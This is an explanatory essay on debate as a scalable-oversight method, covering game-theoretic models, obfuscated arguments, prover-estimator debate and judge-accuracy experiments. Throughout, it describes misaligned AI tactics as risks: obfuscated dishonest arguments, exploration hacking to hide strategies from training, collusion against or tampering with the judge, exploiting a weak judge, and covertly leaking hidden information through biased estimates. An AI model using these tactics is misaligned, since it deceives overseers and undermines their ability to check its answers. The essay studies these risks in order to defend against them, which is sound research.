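In a simplified example, two answers are equally likely, and a judge who investigates alone finds proof of the right one 60% of the time. Otherwise she guesses, so she is wrong 20% of the time overall. Suppose instead that two parties argue, one for each answer. When its answer is right, the first party finds proof 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, so their average is the same as the judge's. If neither produces proof, the judge should rule against the first party, because it would probably have found proof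 if it were right. She is then wrong only when the first party is right but has found nothing, which happens 5% of the time.

If the parties were equally good at finding proof, at 60% each, she would be wrong 20% of the time, just as when she investigated alone. The gain depends on her knowing which party is better informed. If she gets this backwards and rules for the stronger party when neither presents proof, she is wrong 35% of the time. A reviewer may not know how large the capability gap between two AI debaters is, and experiments are needed to measure the effect of such gaps in practice.

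Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a different reason for using opposed parties, which is to motivate the search for evidence. If one investigator must look for evidence for both policy A and policy B, its pay can depend only on what the judge decides. The judge adopts a policy if the investigator finds evidence for that policy alone, and changes nothing if it finds evidence for both or for neither. Paying the investigator when she adopts a policy gives it a reason to stop looking, or to hide what it finds, once it has a good case for one side. Paying it when she changes nothing lets it collect the money without looking. Two advocates, each paid for advancing one policy, both have a reason to search.

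This argument applies quite directly to training by debate, because the judge's verdict is often the only measure of the assistants' work. If a single assistant reports no mistakes and the judge cannot tell whether it searched the whole proof or did not search at all, she cannot reward it for searching thoroughly. A debater rewarded for attacking the proof has a reason to look for mistakes, and the defender has a reason to look for answers to the attack.

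Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, adds that when others cannot observe the judge's preferences, the best arrangement depends on how much freedom she has. More freedom lets her respond more flexibly to the facts, but in Palumbo's model it is also a reason to leave the search for information to the parties.

The judge may also lack time to examine everything the parties find. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied which rules of argument cause the fewest wrong verdicts. In their model, five equally important aspects of a question each favour one side or the other, which gives 32 possible patterns. The side favoured by at least three aspects should win. The judge can hear only two arguments, each citing one aspect that truly favours the speaker.

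If the judge hears one debater and accepts any two favourable aspects as enough, she is wrong in the ten patterns where exactly two aspects favour that debater. A better rule puts aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and requires both aspects to come from the same group. Any three favourable aspects include such a pair, so a debater who deserves to win always can. Under this rule the judge is wrong in only four patterns. Under the best possible rule, which uses both debaters, one replying to the other, she is wrong in only three.

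One rule that achieves this specifies which aspects rebut which. Aspect 2 rebuts aspect 1, aspects 3 and 5 rebut 2, aspect 4 rebuts 3, aspects 2 and 5 rebut 4, and aspects 1 and 4 rebut 5. If the first debater cites aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3, the first debater wins, although the two aspects are equally important. The judge infers that the second debater would have cited aspect 2 if it could. The value of a reply therefore depends on what it answers and on what the debater chose not to say, which a judge who weighs each statement separately would miss.

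### What carries over to AI assistants

In Krishna and Morgan's model, the judge knows the direction and size of each expert's bias. The designers of an AI debate choose the rewards, so they know what each assistant gains from a verdict. They know less about the aims the assistants have learned, since training can produce a model whose aims differ from its reward. The problem is harder with a single assistant chosen for its apparent honesty, because the judge may not know whether it is biased at all. Lipman and Seppi's result requires the least, only a real conflict between the speakers. Even that condition could fail if two AI assistants learned to cooperate against the judge.

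The assumption that evidence cannot be forged holds only for some parts of an AI debate. The reviewer can test a lemma on the empty set, or see whether one short statement follows from three others. But a language model can also invent a reference or a theorem that she cannot check, and she could not check its opponent's denial either. She would learn nothing from a debate made up only of such claims, as in the contest between extremists. Designers can change this by giving her tools for checking quotations, calculations or individual steps, since each check turns some cheap talk into evidence.

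The least realistic assumption in Krishna and Morgan's model is that both experts are perfectly informed, because two AI assistants may share blind spots. In the model, the second expert can keep the first honest without adding any information. An AI opponent also has to find errors, so its knowledge matters as much as its incentives.

The judge in economic models also draws correct inferences from everything the experts say and everything they leave out. Human judges and weak AI models often fail to do this. Milgrom and Roberts found that opposed interests among the experts can reduce the need for this skill, provided the judge recognises valid evidence when she sees it. Their result is less reassuring if she makes systematic mistakes about the evidence itself, because the experts can exploit them.

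## When honesty is the winning strategy in a debate

Unlike the experts in most of the economic models, AI debaters have to work out the truth with limited computing power, and the judge follows only a small part of their reasoning. Honesty is therefore the winning strategy only if the rules favour it, the debaters can find the arguments needed to win honestly, and training leads them to use those arguments.

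Irving and colleagues hoped that if lying in their debate game is harder than refuting a lie, both assistants would, in every equilibrium, tell the truth as convincingly as they could and look for whatever the other had missed. They also hoped that self-play would then find strategies close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

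"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks where to go on vacation. One assistant answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that her passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If she had stopped the debate before that reply, she would have chosen wrongly. The debate should end only when one side has no reply that it expects to change her mind. If the first assistant switches to Hawaii, it loses, because it has admitted that Alaska was not the best answer.

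A debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The result is evidence about the whole tree only if both sides choose their strongest statement at every turn.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows only moderately as questions get longer. If the judge reads one fixed argument, it can settle the questions in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that the judge can check. If two perfect debaters take turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a far larger class, though nobody has proved it.

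When both sides play perfectly, the debater arguing for "yes" wins exactly when there is an opening statement such that for every reply there is an answer, and so on to the end, such that the judge says yes. Every question in PSPACE can be put in this form, so debate with perfect play can decide all of them. Shamir's theorem covers the same questions with a single assistant, but its method does not work with human judgment.

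Counting prime numbers shows how the game exposes a debater who lies. Suppose the first debater claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six.

1. It must divide its count between the numbers below 8, which include four primes, and those from 8 to 15, which include two. If it reports the four correctly, it must claim three in the upper half, and its opponent disputes that.
2. It must now divide the three between 8–11 and 12–15, which really contain one prime each. If it gives the first group one, it must claim two in the second.
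3. The range 12–13 contains one prime, so it must claim another in 14–15.
4. It has to say which of these two numbers is prime. The judge checks the number and finds that it isn't.

The debater could choose where to put the extra prime but had to put it somewhere. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. Doubling the range adds one step, so a debate about all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits takes 1,000 steps.

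One of the theorem's three assumptions is that both debaters play perfectly, so the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. This is easy for primes below 16, but counting the primes with up to 100 decimal digits would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite.

The judge must also be right about the small claim at the end. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and nobody knows whether human judges are good enough for the result to apply to them. Irving and colleagues suggest a partial test. If each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion near the end of the debate, the method is not working. They also propose that the judge reward a debater that successfully argues that the question is too hard to settle in the time allowed, since otherwise one debater has to win with an unsupported answer.

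The third assumption is that the rewards stay strictly opposed. A debater able to tamper with the debate software could make both sides win every time. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The assumption of perfect play was the first to cause trouble in practice. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Barnes and Christiano found ways to block several dishonest tactics. Some debaters, for example, made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no information about which meaning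 has since become convenient.

They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. Suppose the assistant defending the reviewer's proof divides "the proof is sound" into 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true, but one is false. Both assistants have good reason to think the proof fails somewhere, but neither knows where.

The attacker has to choose one sub-claim to dispute, so it guesses. The reviewer finds that sub-claim true 99 times in 100, so a defender of the flawed proof wins 99% of debates, while a defender of a sound proof wins all of them. If each sub-claim is divided into another 100 and only one of the 10,000 pieces is flawed, the defender of the flawed proof wins 99.99% of the time, and training would barely reward honesty.

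The attacker could tell the reviewer that one sub-claim is false and admit that it does not know which. But an attacker facing a sound proof could say the same, and every step she checked would look equally good in both cases. She could tell the cases apart if she knew the attacker would have found any flaw that existed. Barnes and Christiano point out that this may be untrue, or true for a reason the honest side cannot explain to her, such as an intuition formed from many examples.

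Cryptography provides a simple case. A quick test shows that the huge number RSA-2048 is a product of smaller numbers, its factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent that could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. Their physics arguments had no such telltale feature, and Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying.

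In this strategy, the debater starts with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true. It picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and argues that the sub-claim supports the answer. It then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything. It can do this without knowing which sub-claims are false.

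Honest arguments are not much easier to check than dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments as trees of claims. The trees already had 20 to 30 claims with less than half of each filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to reach the right verdict. An expert may have excellent reasons for a conclusion but be unable to break them into steps a layperson can follow.

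Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find its flaws. The argument must be short, or be wrong only if many of its parts are wrong. This restriction reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins. It also weakens the best case for using an opponent, because the easiest arguments to obfuscate are long ones that a single hidden mistake can ruin.

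### Asking the opponent for probabilities

The attacker in the example loses because the rules require it to find the false sub-claim. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) remove that requirement. One assistant, the prover, answers the question and divides its answer into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each sub-claim. The prover then picks a sub-claim and must say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They debate that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

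When the prover correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. It loses when its prediction is wrong. In every round but the last, the rules measure the error by comparing the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probabilities it now gives to the parts of that claim. In the last round, they compare the estimator's probability with the person's judgment. The prover also earns more at the start if the estimator gives the prover's answer a high probability.

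In the earlier example with 100 sub-claims, the estimator treats the proof as certainly unsound, with exactly one false sub-claim that is equally likely to be any of the 100. Each sub-claim therefore has a 99% probability of being true, even though the proof as a whole is unsound. The prover gets no reward for its initial answer. If it challenges the 99% for one sub-claim as too low, it gains 0.01 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so it no longer gains from hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

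A dishonest estimator can give the same figures for a sound proof. The honest prover then gains only 0.01 on whichever sub-claim it picks, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the proof. The protocol accepts neither sound nor flawed arguments of this kind because it cannot distinguish between them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if 40 of 60 studies support a drug and the conclusion is that most do, at least a quarter of the 40 must be wrong to overturn it. The probability of that is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. When 100 sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 100 because a single error can overturn the conclusion.

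The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover that can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* levels of sub-claims, however powerful the estimator is. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. If a prover is right on only 60% of questions, an estimator that needs not too much more computation than the prover can hold its average reward to about 0.6/256. Developers could therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether training had succeeded. This upper limit holds even when the prover's argument is unstable, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe.

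These guarantees are weaker than those of 2018. They hold on average over a set of questions, so the prover may still be wrong on a few. They also depend on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses its best response, so the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does.

The proof does not provide a practical way to find that estimator either, because it constructs one using the correct answers, which nobody has. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100, so the prover would have to arrange a long argument in many levels with only a few sub-claims each.

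A prover can sometimes avoid instability by arguing differently. Claiming that every line of a program is right is an unstable argument, but a programmer who supplies many overlapping tests can still be believed if a few are discounted. The reviewer's proof is harder to rearrange because every lemma has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical steps, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

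### A limit that better rules cannot remove

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents simpler rules for the same class of stable arguments. The prover divides its claim into sub-claims and commits to an answer for each. If the opponent shows that the argument is less stable than the rules allow, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks one sub-claim at random, and the prover must defend it in the same way. At the bottom level, the judge rules on a single claim.

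The opponent needs to know how the conclusion depends on the answers, but not which answer is false. It sets the odds of picking each sub-claim so that, whenever a combination of false answers could reverse the conclusion, it has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one of them. For the drug studies, it picks evenly among the 40 that the prover counts as favourable. If the prover is wrong that a majority are favourable, at least 10 of those 40 answers are false.

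| Argument | ρ | Chance that one random pick exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies support the drug, and 40 of 60 do | 4 | at least 25% |
| Most studies support the drug, and 50 of 99 do | 50 | at least 2% |
| 100 sub-claims must all be true | 100 | at least 1% |

Suppose an argument has three levels, with 60 sub-claims at each division and ρ = 4 throughout. A single debate has at least a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false answer. Repeating the debate 191 times raises that chance to at least 95%, whereas checking every bottom-level claim would take 216,000 judgments.

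This calculation assumes that the judge is never wrong about a final claim. If she mistakenly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest prover would lose at least one of the 191 debates about 85% of the time. A single loss would then be weak evidence of dishonesty, so she would have to compare how often provers lose.

Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be easier to reach in training than a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they report no experiments.

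They also prove that no other rules could do much better. Suppose an honest opponent and the judge work together and can see the whole argument, but can check a bottom-level claim only by asking for a human judgment. If the argument has a sensitivity of ρ at each of *d* levels, they still need on the order of ρ^*d* judgments to detect a false conclusion reliably. For 100 sub-claims that must all be true, this is no better than checking them one by one.

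This limit does not apply to an opponent that can recognise the false sub-claim without asking for human judgments. So the theory still allows for an opponent to help the reviewer with her proof. But this would depend on the opponent's knowledge of category theory, which no rules of debate can guarantee.

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Even where honesty is the best strategy, debaters have to learn it in training and keep using it. Irving and colleagues described how they might stop. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how, so one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Developers can make such cycles less likely by having each debater also face opponents saved from earlier in training, but this does not always work.

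UK AISI's sketch of a safety case begins with the claim that training has come close to the best equilibrium of the whole game. To support it, developers would have to show that suitable strategies exist for systems of realistic size, that training has converged, and that it has not converged on something worse. A proof could establish that the strategies exist, and shrinking gains from further training would be evidence of convergence. There is little evidence for the last claim. Efficient methods exist for finding Stackelberg equilibria when all strategies fit in a table, but a language model has too many strategies for that.

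UK AISI's main worry about the third is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A debater might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Its rewards would level off, and training would seem complete. The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to let a trusted model make many attempts at each problem and use the best of them to estimate how much reward the debater is missing. UK AISI says it does not yet know how to obtain robust guarantees.

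Two further premises concern the equilibrium itself. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that would expand every argument and counterargument and ask people to judge every branch. It assumes that this procedure would usually give true answers and that small errors would not change them. The procedure could give false answers if a debater used a word in different senses in different branches, because a person judging a single branch would not notice. UK AISI also offers no evidence that small errors would leave the answers unchanged, which is the stability condition again.

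Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first complete attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover had to argue that a given answer was correct. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) judged the final claims in place of a person.

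Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round of training to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judging model's rulings. They updated the prover every fifth round with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much in up to 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities did not improve steadily. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every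 level.

Guan and Hou list four assumptions of the theory that failed in their experiment:

- The estimator did not learn to give accurate probabilities.
- The prover did not divide claims into stable sets of relevant sub-claims.
- The prover did not learn to respond well to the estimator.
- The judging models gave noisy rewards that were only weakly related to correctness.

Their results do not establish their conclusion that incentives that work in theory fail to produce strategies that training can learn, which would make the problem structural and not merely one of scale. The smallest prover was updated once every five rounds and changed at most 20 times, so its failure to adapt is little evidence of where longer training would lead. A prover that hardly changed is also poor evidence for the abstract's claim that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator. The estimator's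 training target also differed from the directly opposed reward in the theorem.

Guan and Hou acknowledge that they used small models and shallow debates and did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that a prover must be able to divide claims sensibly before it can learn anything from the rewards. They recommend first training the estimator separately and restricting sub-claims to a few fixed types, such as a quotation or a statement that one claim follows from another.

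### Winning honestly for another purpose

Even if training succeeds and the debaters give correct answers, a debater usually has several honest ways to win, and the reward does not affect which one it chooses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater could do with this freedom. In the paper's example, a debater must show that a bridge is unsafe. It is also trying to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not part of the question. So it selects true evidence that the bridge is unsafe that also points to poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict, and the opponent has no false statement to attack.

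When a question has several correct answers, the choice among them can reveal hidden information. For example, a list contains several marked entries, and the task is to name any one of them. A hidden fact determines whether three-quarters of the marked entries are in the first half of the list or the second. A program that searches at random always gives a correct answer, but the position of the entry it names is a clue to the hidden fact. A program that already knows the fact can strengthen the clue by searching one half more often, while still giving only correct answers.

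Holland and colleagues prove a similar result for doubly-efficient debate. In the version they use, one debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation, and the other may challenge any report. The debater estimates each probability honestly, then shifts the estimate slightly up or down depending on the hidden fact. The rules have to tolerate small errors because both sides are estimating. If the shift is small enough, the debater's chance of winning against an honest opponent changes by less than 1.4 percentage points.

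Meanwhile, the judge receives a series of faint hints about the hidden fact. If Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps, the information in these hints grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until the fact is fully revealed. Even in the least sensitive computations that the theorem covers, the shift must be smaller than 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. This makes the formal result less alarming for short debates, but in ordinary language a debater can do much more than slightly adjust a number.

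The result also concerns how much the judge could learn from the debate, not whether the debate misleads her. The hidden fact may be true and harmless for her to learn. Learning it matters if the information should have stayed confidential, or if the choice of evidence leads her to a conclusion that a fuller account would not support.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also challenge the average error over a series of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, so a constant shift stands out in the average. With a window of at least 256 steps, this check covers the largest shift that the original rules are certain to miss, and any larger one. A debater that keeps shifting its reports by a detectable amount then wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest one with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge has to do more work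 to settle such challenges.

The guarantee applies only to shifts that persist in one direction, so a debater that alternated between directions could keep its average error near zero. A similar check would be difficult in the bridge debate because somebody would first have to decide what counts as a neutral selection of the evidence.

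## Experiments comparing two debaters with one consultant

The theorems about debate describe debaters trained close to an equilibrium. Most experiments that compare debate with consultancy skip this training. Researchers ask people or language models to argue for an answer, show the arguments to a judge, and count how often the judge chooses correctly. This tests whether opposition helps a judge with the arguments debaters can already produce, but not how debaters would argue after long training to win. A good result therefore supports debate as a training method only indirectly.

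The researchers also need questions that they know the answers to but the judge needs help to answer. They can hide a text from the judge that the assistants can read, or they can give everyone the same question and choose a less capable judge. Debate has done much better in experiments with a hidden text.

### Early studies with a hidden text

The studies from before 2025 used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Most used QuALITY, a set of reading questions on which Guan and Hou later trained their models. The assistants can read a science-fiction story of several thousand words, while the judge sees only a question and two possible answers. The assistants may quote from the story, and software marks the genuine quotations, but the judge cannot check anything else they say about the story.

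According to Carro and colleagues, the first attempts, in 2022, used short debates and did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues had more success a year later. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as judges and debaters. The judge could question the assistants and decided when to stop. A consultant could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the total text per round was the same.

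*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters and tested people and models as judges. In both studies the consultant was assigned an answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time.

| Study | Judge | Assistants | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
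| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With human debaters, debate's ten-point advantage in the first row was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The judges' scores show a larger problem with consultancy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round, so stopping immediately and answering 50–50 would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 with human consultants, so on this measure they would have done better to answer 50–50 immediately than to question a consultant. They still chose the right answer 74% of the time with consultants, but they made some very confident mistakes, and giving the right answer a probability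 of only 5% loses 4.3 points.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judge. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. With only 163 GPT-4 sessions, the difference between debate and consultancy has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the data are just compatible with an advantage as large as the one with human debaters.

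Michael and colleagues also studied why judges reached wrong verdicts. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with human consultants, the judge had failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The researchers expected more skilful assistants to make consultancy worse and debate better, but acknowledged that dishonest debaters would improve too.

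Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by making their models more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This method needs no answer key, so developers could also use it on questions nobody can answer. Khan and colleagues then compared 20 debaters built from four language models in a tournament. The more often a debater won, the more accurate the judge was when two copies of that debater argued with each other, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

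Persuasion helped in debate because all the debaters were better at defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. With consultants, selection improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for right answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending the truth and bad at defending falsehoods, which left more room for improvement on the dishonest side.

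Much of the judge's poor accuracy in consultancy comes from agreeing with the consultant too often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), notes that the model judge agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Suppose that the judge agrees in 90 of 100 sessions, and that the consultant defends the right answer in 50 of them. Even if the judge accepts all 50 right answers, it must also accept 40 wrong ones, so it is right at most 60 times. A judge that tends to agree will do badly with a consultant who is assigned an answer to defend, however good the arguments are, whereas in a debate it cannot agree with both sides.

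Human judges did better than models under every arrangement. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not change the judges' accuracy.

Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to detect the invention.

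### When the judge has the same information

The reviewer of the long proof can read every page but lacks skill, and hiding a text from a judge does not reproduce that weakness. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in which the judge saw everything the assistants saw. Of its nine sets of questions, three hid a text from the judge, five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with nothing hidden, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and four models of different strengths acted as judges.

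Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. The judges also answered the questions without help, and beating those answers is the harder test. It matters because an assistant that leaves the judge no better off is useless for oversight. When a text was hidden from the judges, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, a small model called Gemma 7B. Judges did better still when they could read the text themselves.

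When nothing was hidden, most of the benefit disappeared:

- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two mid-strength judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. With the mid-strength judges, debate had a small benefit over consultancy or none.

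They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve came from a set of short logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. The theory assumes that the judge can settle a small enough dispute once the debaters have found it, but in these debates the judge often failed to do so.

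More persuasive debaters still made the judge more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than in QuALITY. Adding rounds or choosing the best of four arguments made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues also point out that, in the results of Khan and colleagues, a judge who saw only the quotations from the story did better than one who saw the quotations together with the arguments, so the debaters may have helped on this task mainly by finding the right passages.

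### Whether consultancy had a fair chance

Assigned consultancy is a deliberately harsh comparison because it simulates the worst that RLHF might produce. But most assistants are not wrong half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed that the untrusted assistant choose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues explain that this is closer to how developers would train and use an assistant.

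The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In the tasks with a hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was right 88% of the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore be right 88% of the time in open consultancy, but only 50% in assigned consultancy. When debate beats assigned consultancy, the gap partly reflects the consultant having to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary assistant would not have to do.

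Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it believes and the other must oppose it. When the text was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with the consultant. Debate therefore loses its advantage in overall accuracy when the consultant can choose its answer.

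Debate can still provide a better training signal, even when its judges are less accurate. The judges found consultants about as convincing when they had chosen the wrong answer as when they had chosen the right one. In debate, judges rejected wrong choices far more often, though they also rejected some right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge of debates accepts 85% of an assistant's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the assistant is right 88% of the time, the judge is right in 0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 81% of cases. A judge who always agrees is right in 88% of cases, but training on her verdicts would not favor right answers, because she rewards right and wrong ones equally.

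A weakness of this comparison is that Kenton and colleagues reused those of their existing sessions in which the assigned side happened to match the answer the model gave when asked directly, instead of running new sessions in which the model chose a side. The wrong answers in these sessions also came from harder questions than average, which makes them harder for any judge to catch.

The fairer baseline depends on the kind of assistant the judge is worried about. Open consultancy suits an assistant that usually tries to be right and sometimes fails, while assigned consultancy is closer to one that will defend any answer. Neither represents an assistant that has trained against the judge for a long time, since its wrong answers would tend to be the ones she finds most plausible.

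Arnesen and colleagues instead gave the judge a consultant for each side. This matters because in debate, unlike in ordinary consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the debaters can answer each other. In their "double consultancy", the judge reads the case for each answer in a single transcript, but neither consultant has seen the other's arguments. In a weaker version, the judge reads the two cases separately and the researchers average the verdicts. The questions again came from QuALITY.

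| Arrangement | What the judge gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, judged separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies | 77% |

Hearing and comparing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. Refutation accounts for at most two, and even those may be due to training, since the debaters had trained with an opponent and the consultants had not. Single-round debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, were as accurate as two-round debates.

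These results are discouraging for the reviewer. When the question is about a story, the honest debater can usually win by quoting a passage that supports its answer. A sound proof has no such passage, and a flawed one can look equally good until someone attacks the false lemma. The reviewer therefore needs rebuttal, the part of debate for which these experiments found the least evidence.

### An opponent as protection for a weak judge

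Arnesen and colleagues also trained their assistants, small Llama models with 8 billion parameters, to win the approval of a GPT-4 Turbo judge. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points, while training the consultants had no clear effect. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultants seem to have quoted fewer, and nearly all the quotations in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

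The researchers then had a different model, GPT-4o, judge the same speeches. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Much of what the consultants had learned worked only on the original judge, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit it.

Image experiments published in August 2026 test this effect under much tighter control. They extend a game from Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper in which a weak judge must recognise a picture from a small part of it. The new version divides the picture into 36 squares and shows four of them to the judge, a small image classifier. A consultant names what the picture shows and chooses all four squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first assistant's answer.

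The assistants are search procedures that can find the best move exactly, so the researchers can set how strongly they optimise for winning. The settings range from choosing squares at random to choosing whichever squares move the judge most in the assistant's favour. The researchers scored the answer the first assistant named, since that is the answer a user would receive.

The judge had learned from random squares and did not change during the game. As the consultant searched harder, its answers became less accurate on all six sets of images, by between 3 and 23 percentage points. There are 58,905 ways to choose four squares out of 36, and some of them make a picture of one thing look to the judge like another. A consultant that searches hard enough finds these selections and gives the answer they make most convincing. In debate, accuracy with the most search stayed within about four percentage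 points of accuracy with the least, because an opponent who controls half the squares can usually spoil a misleading selection.

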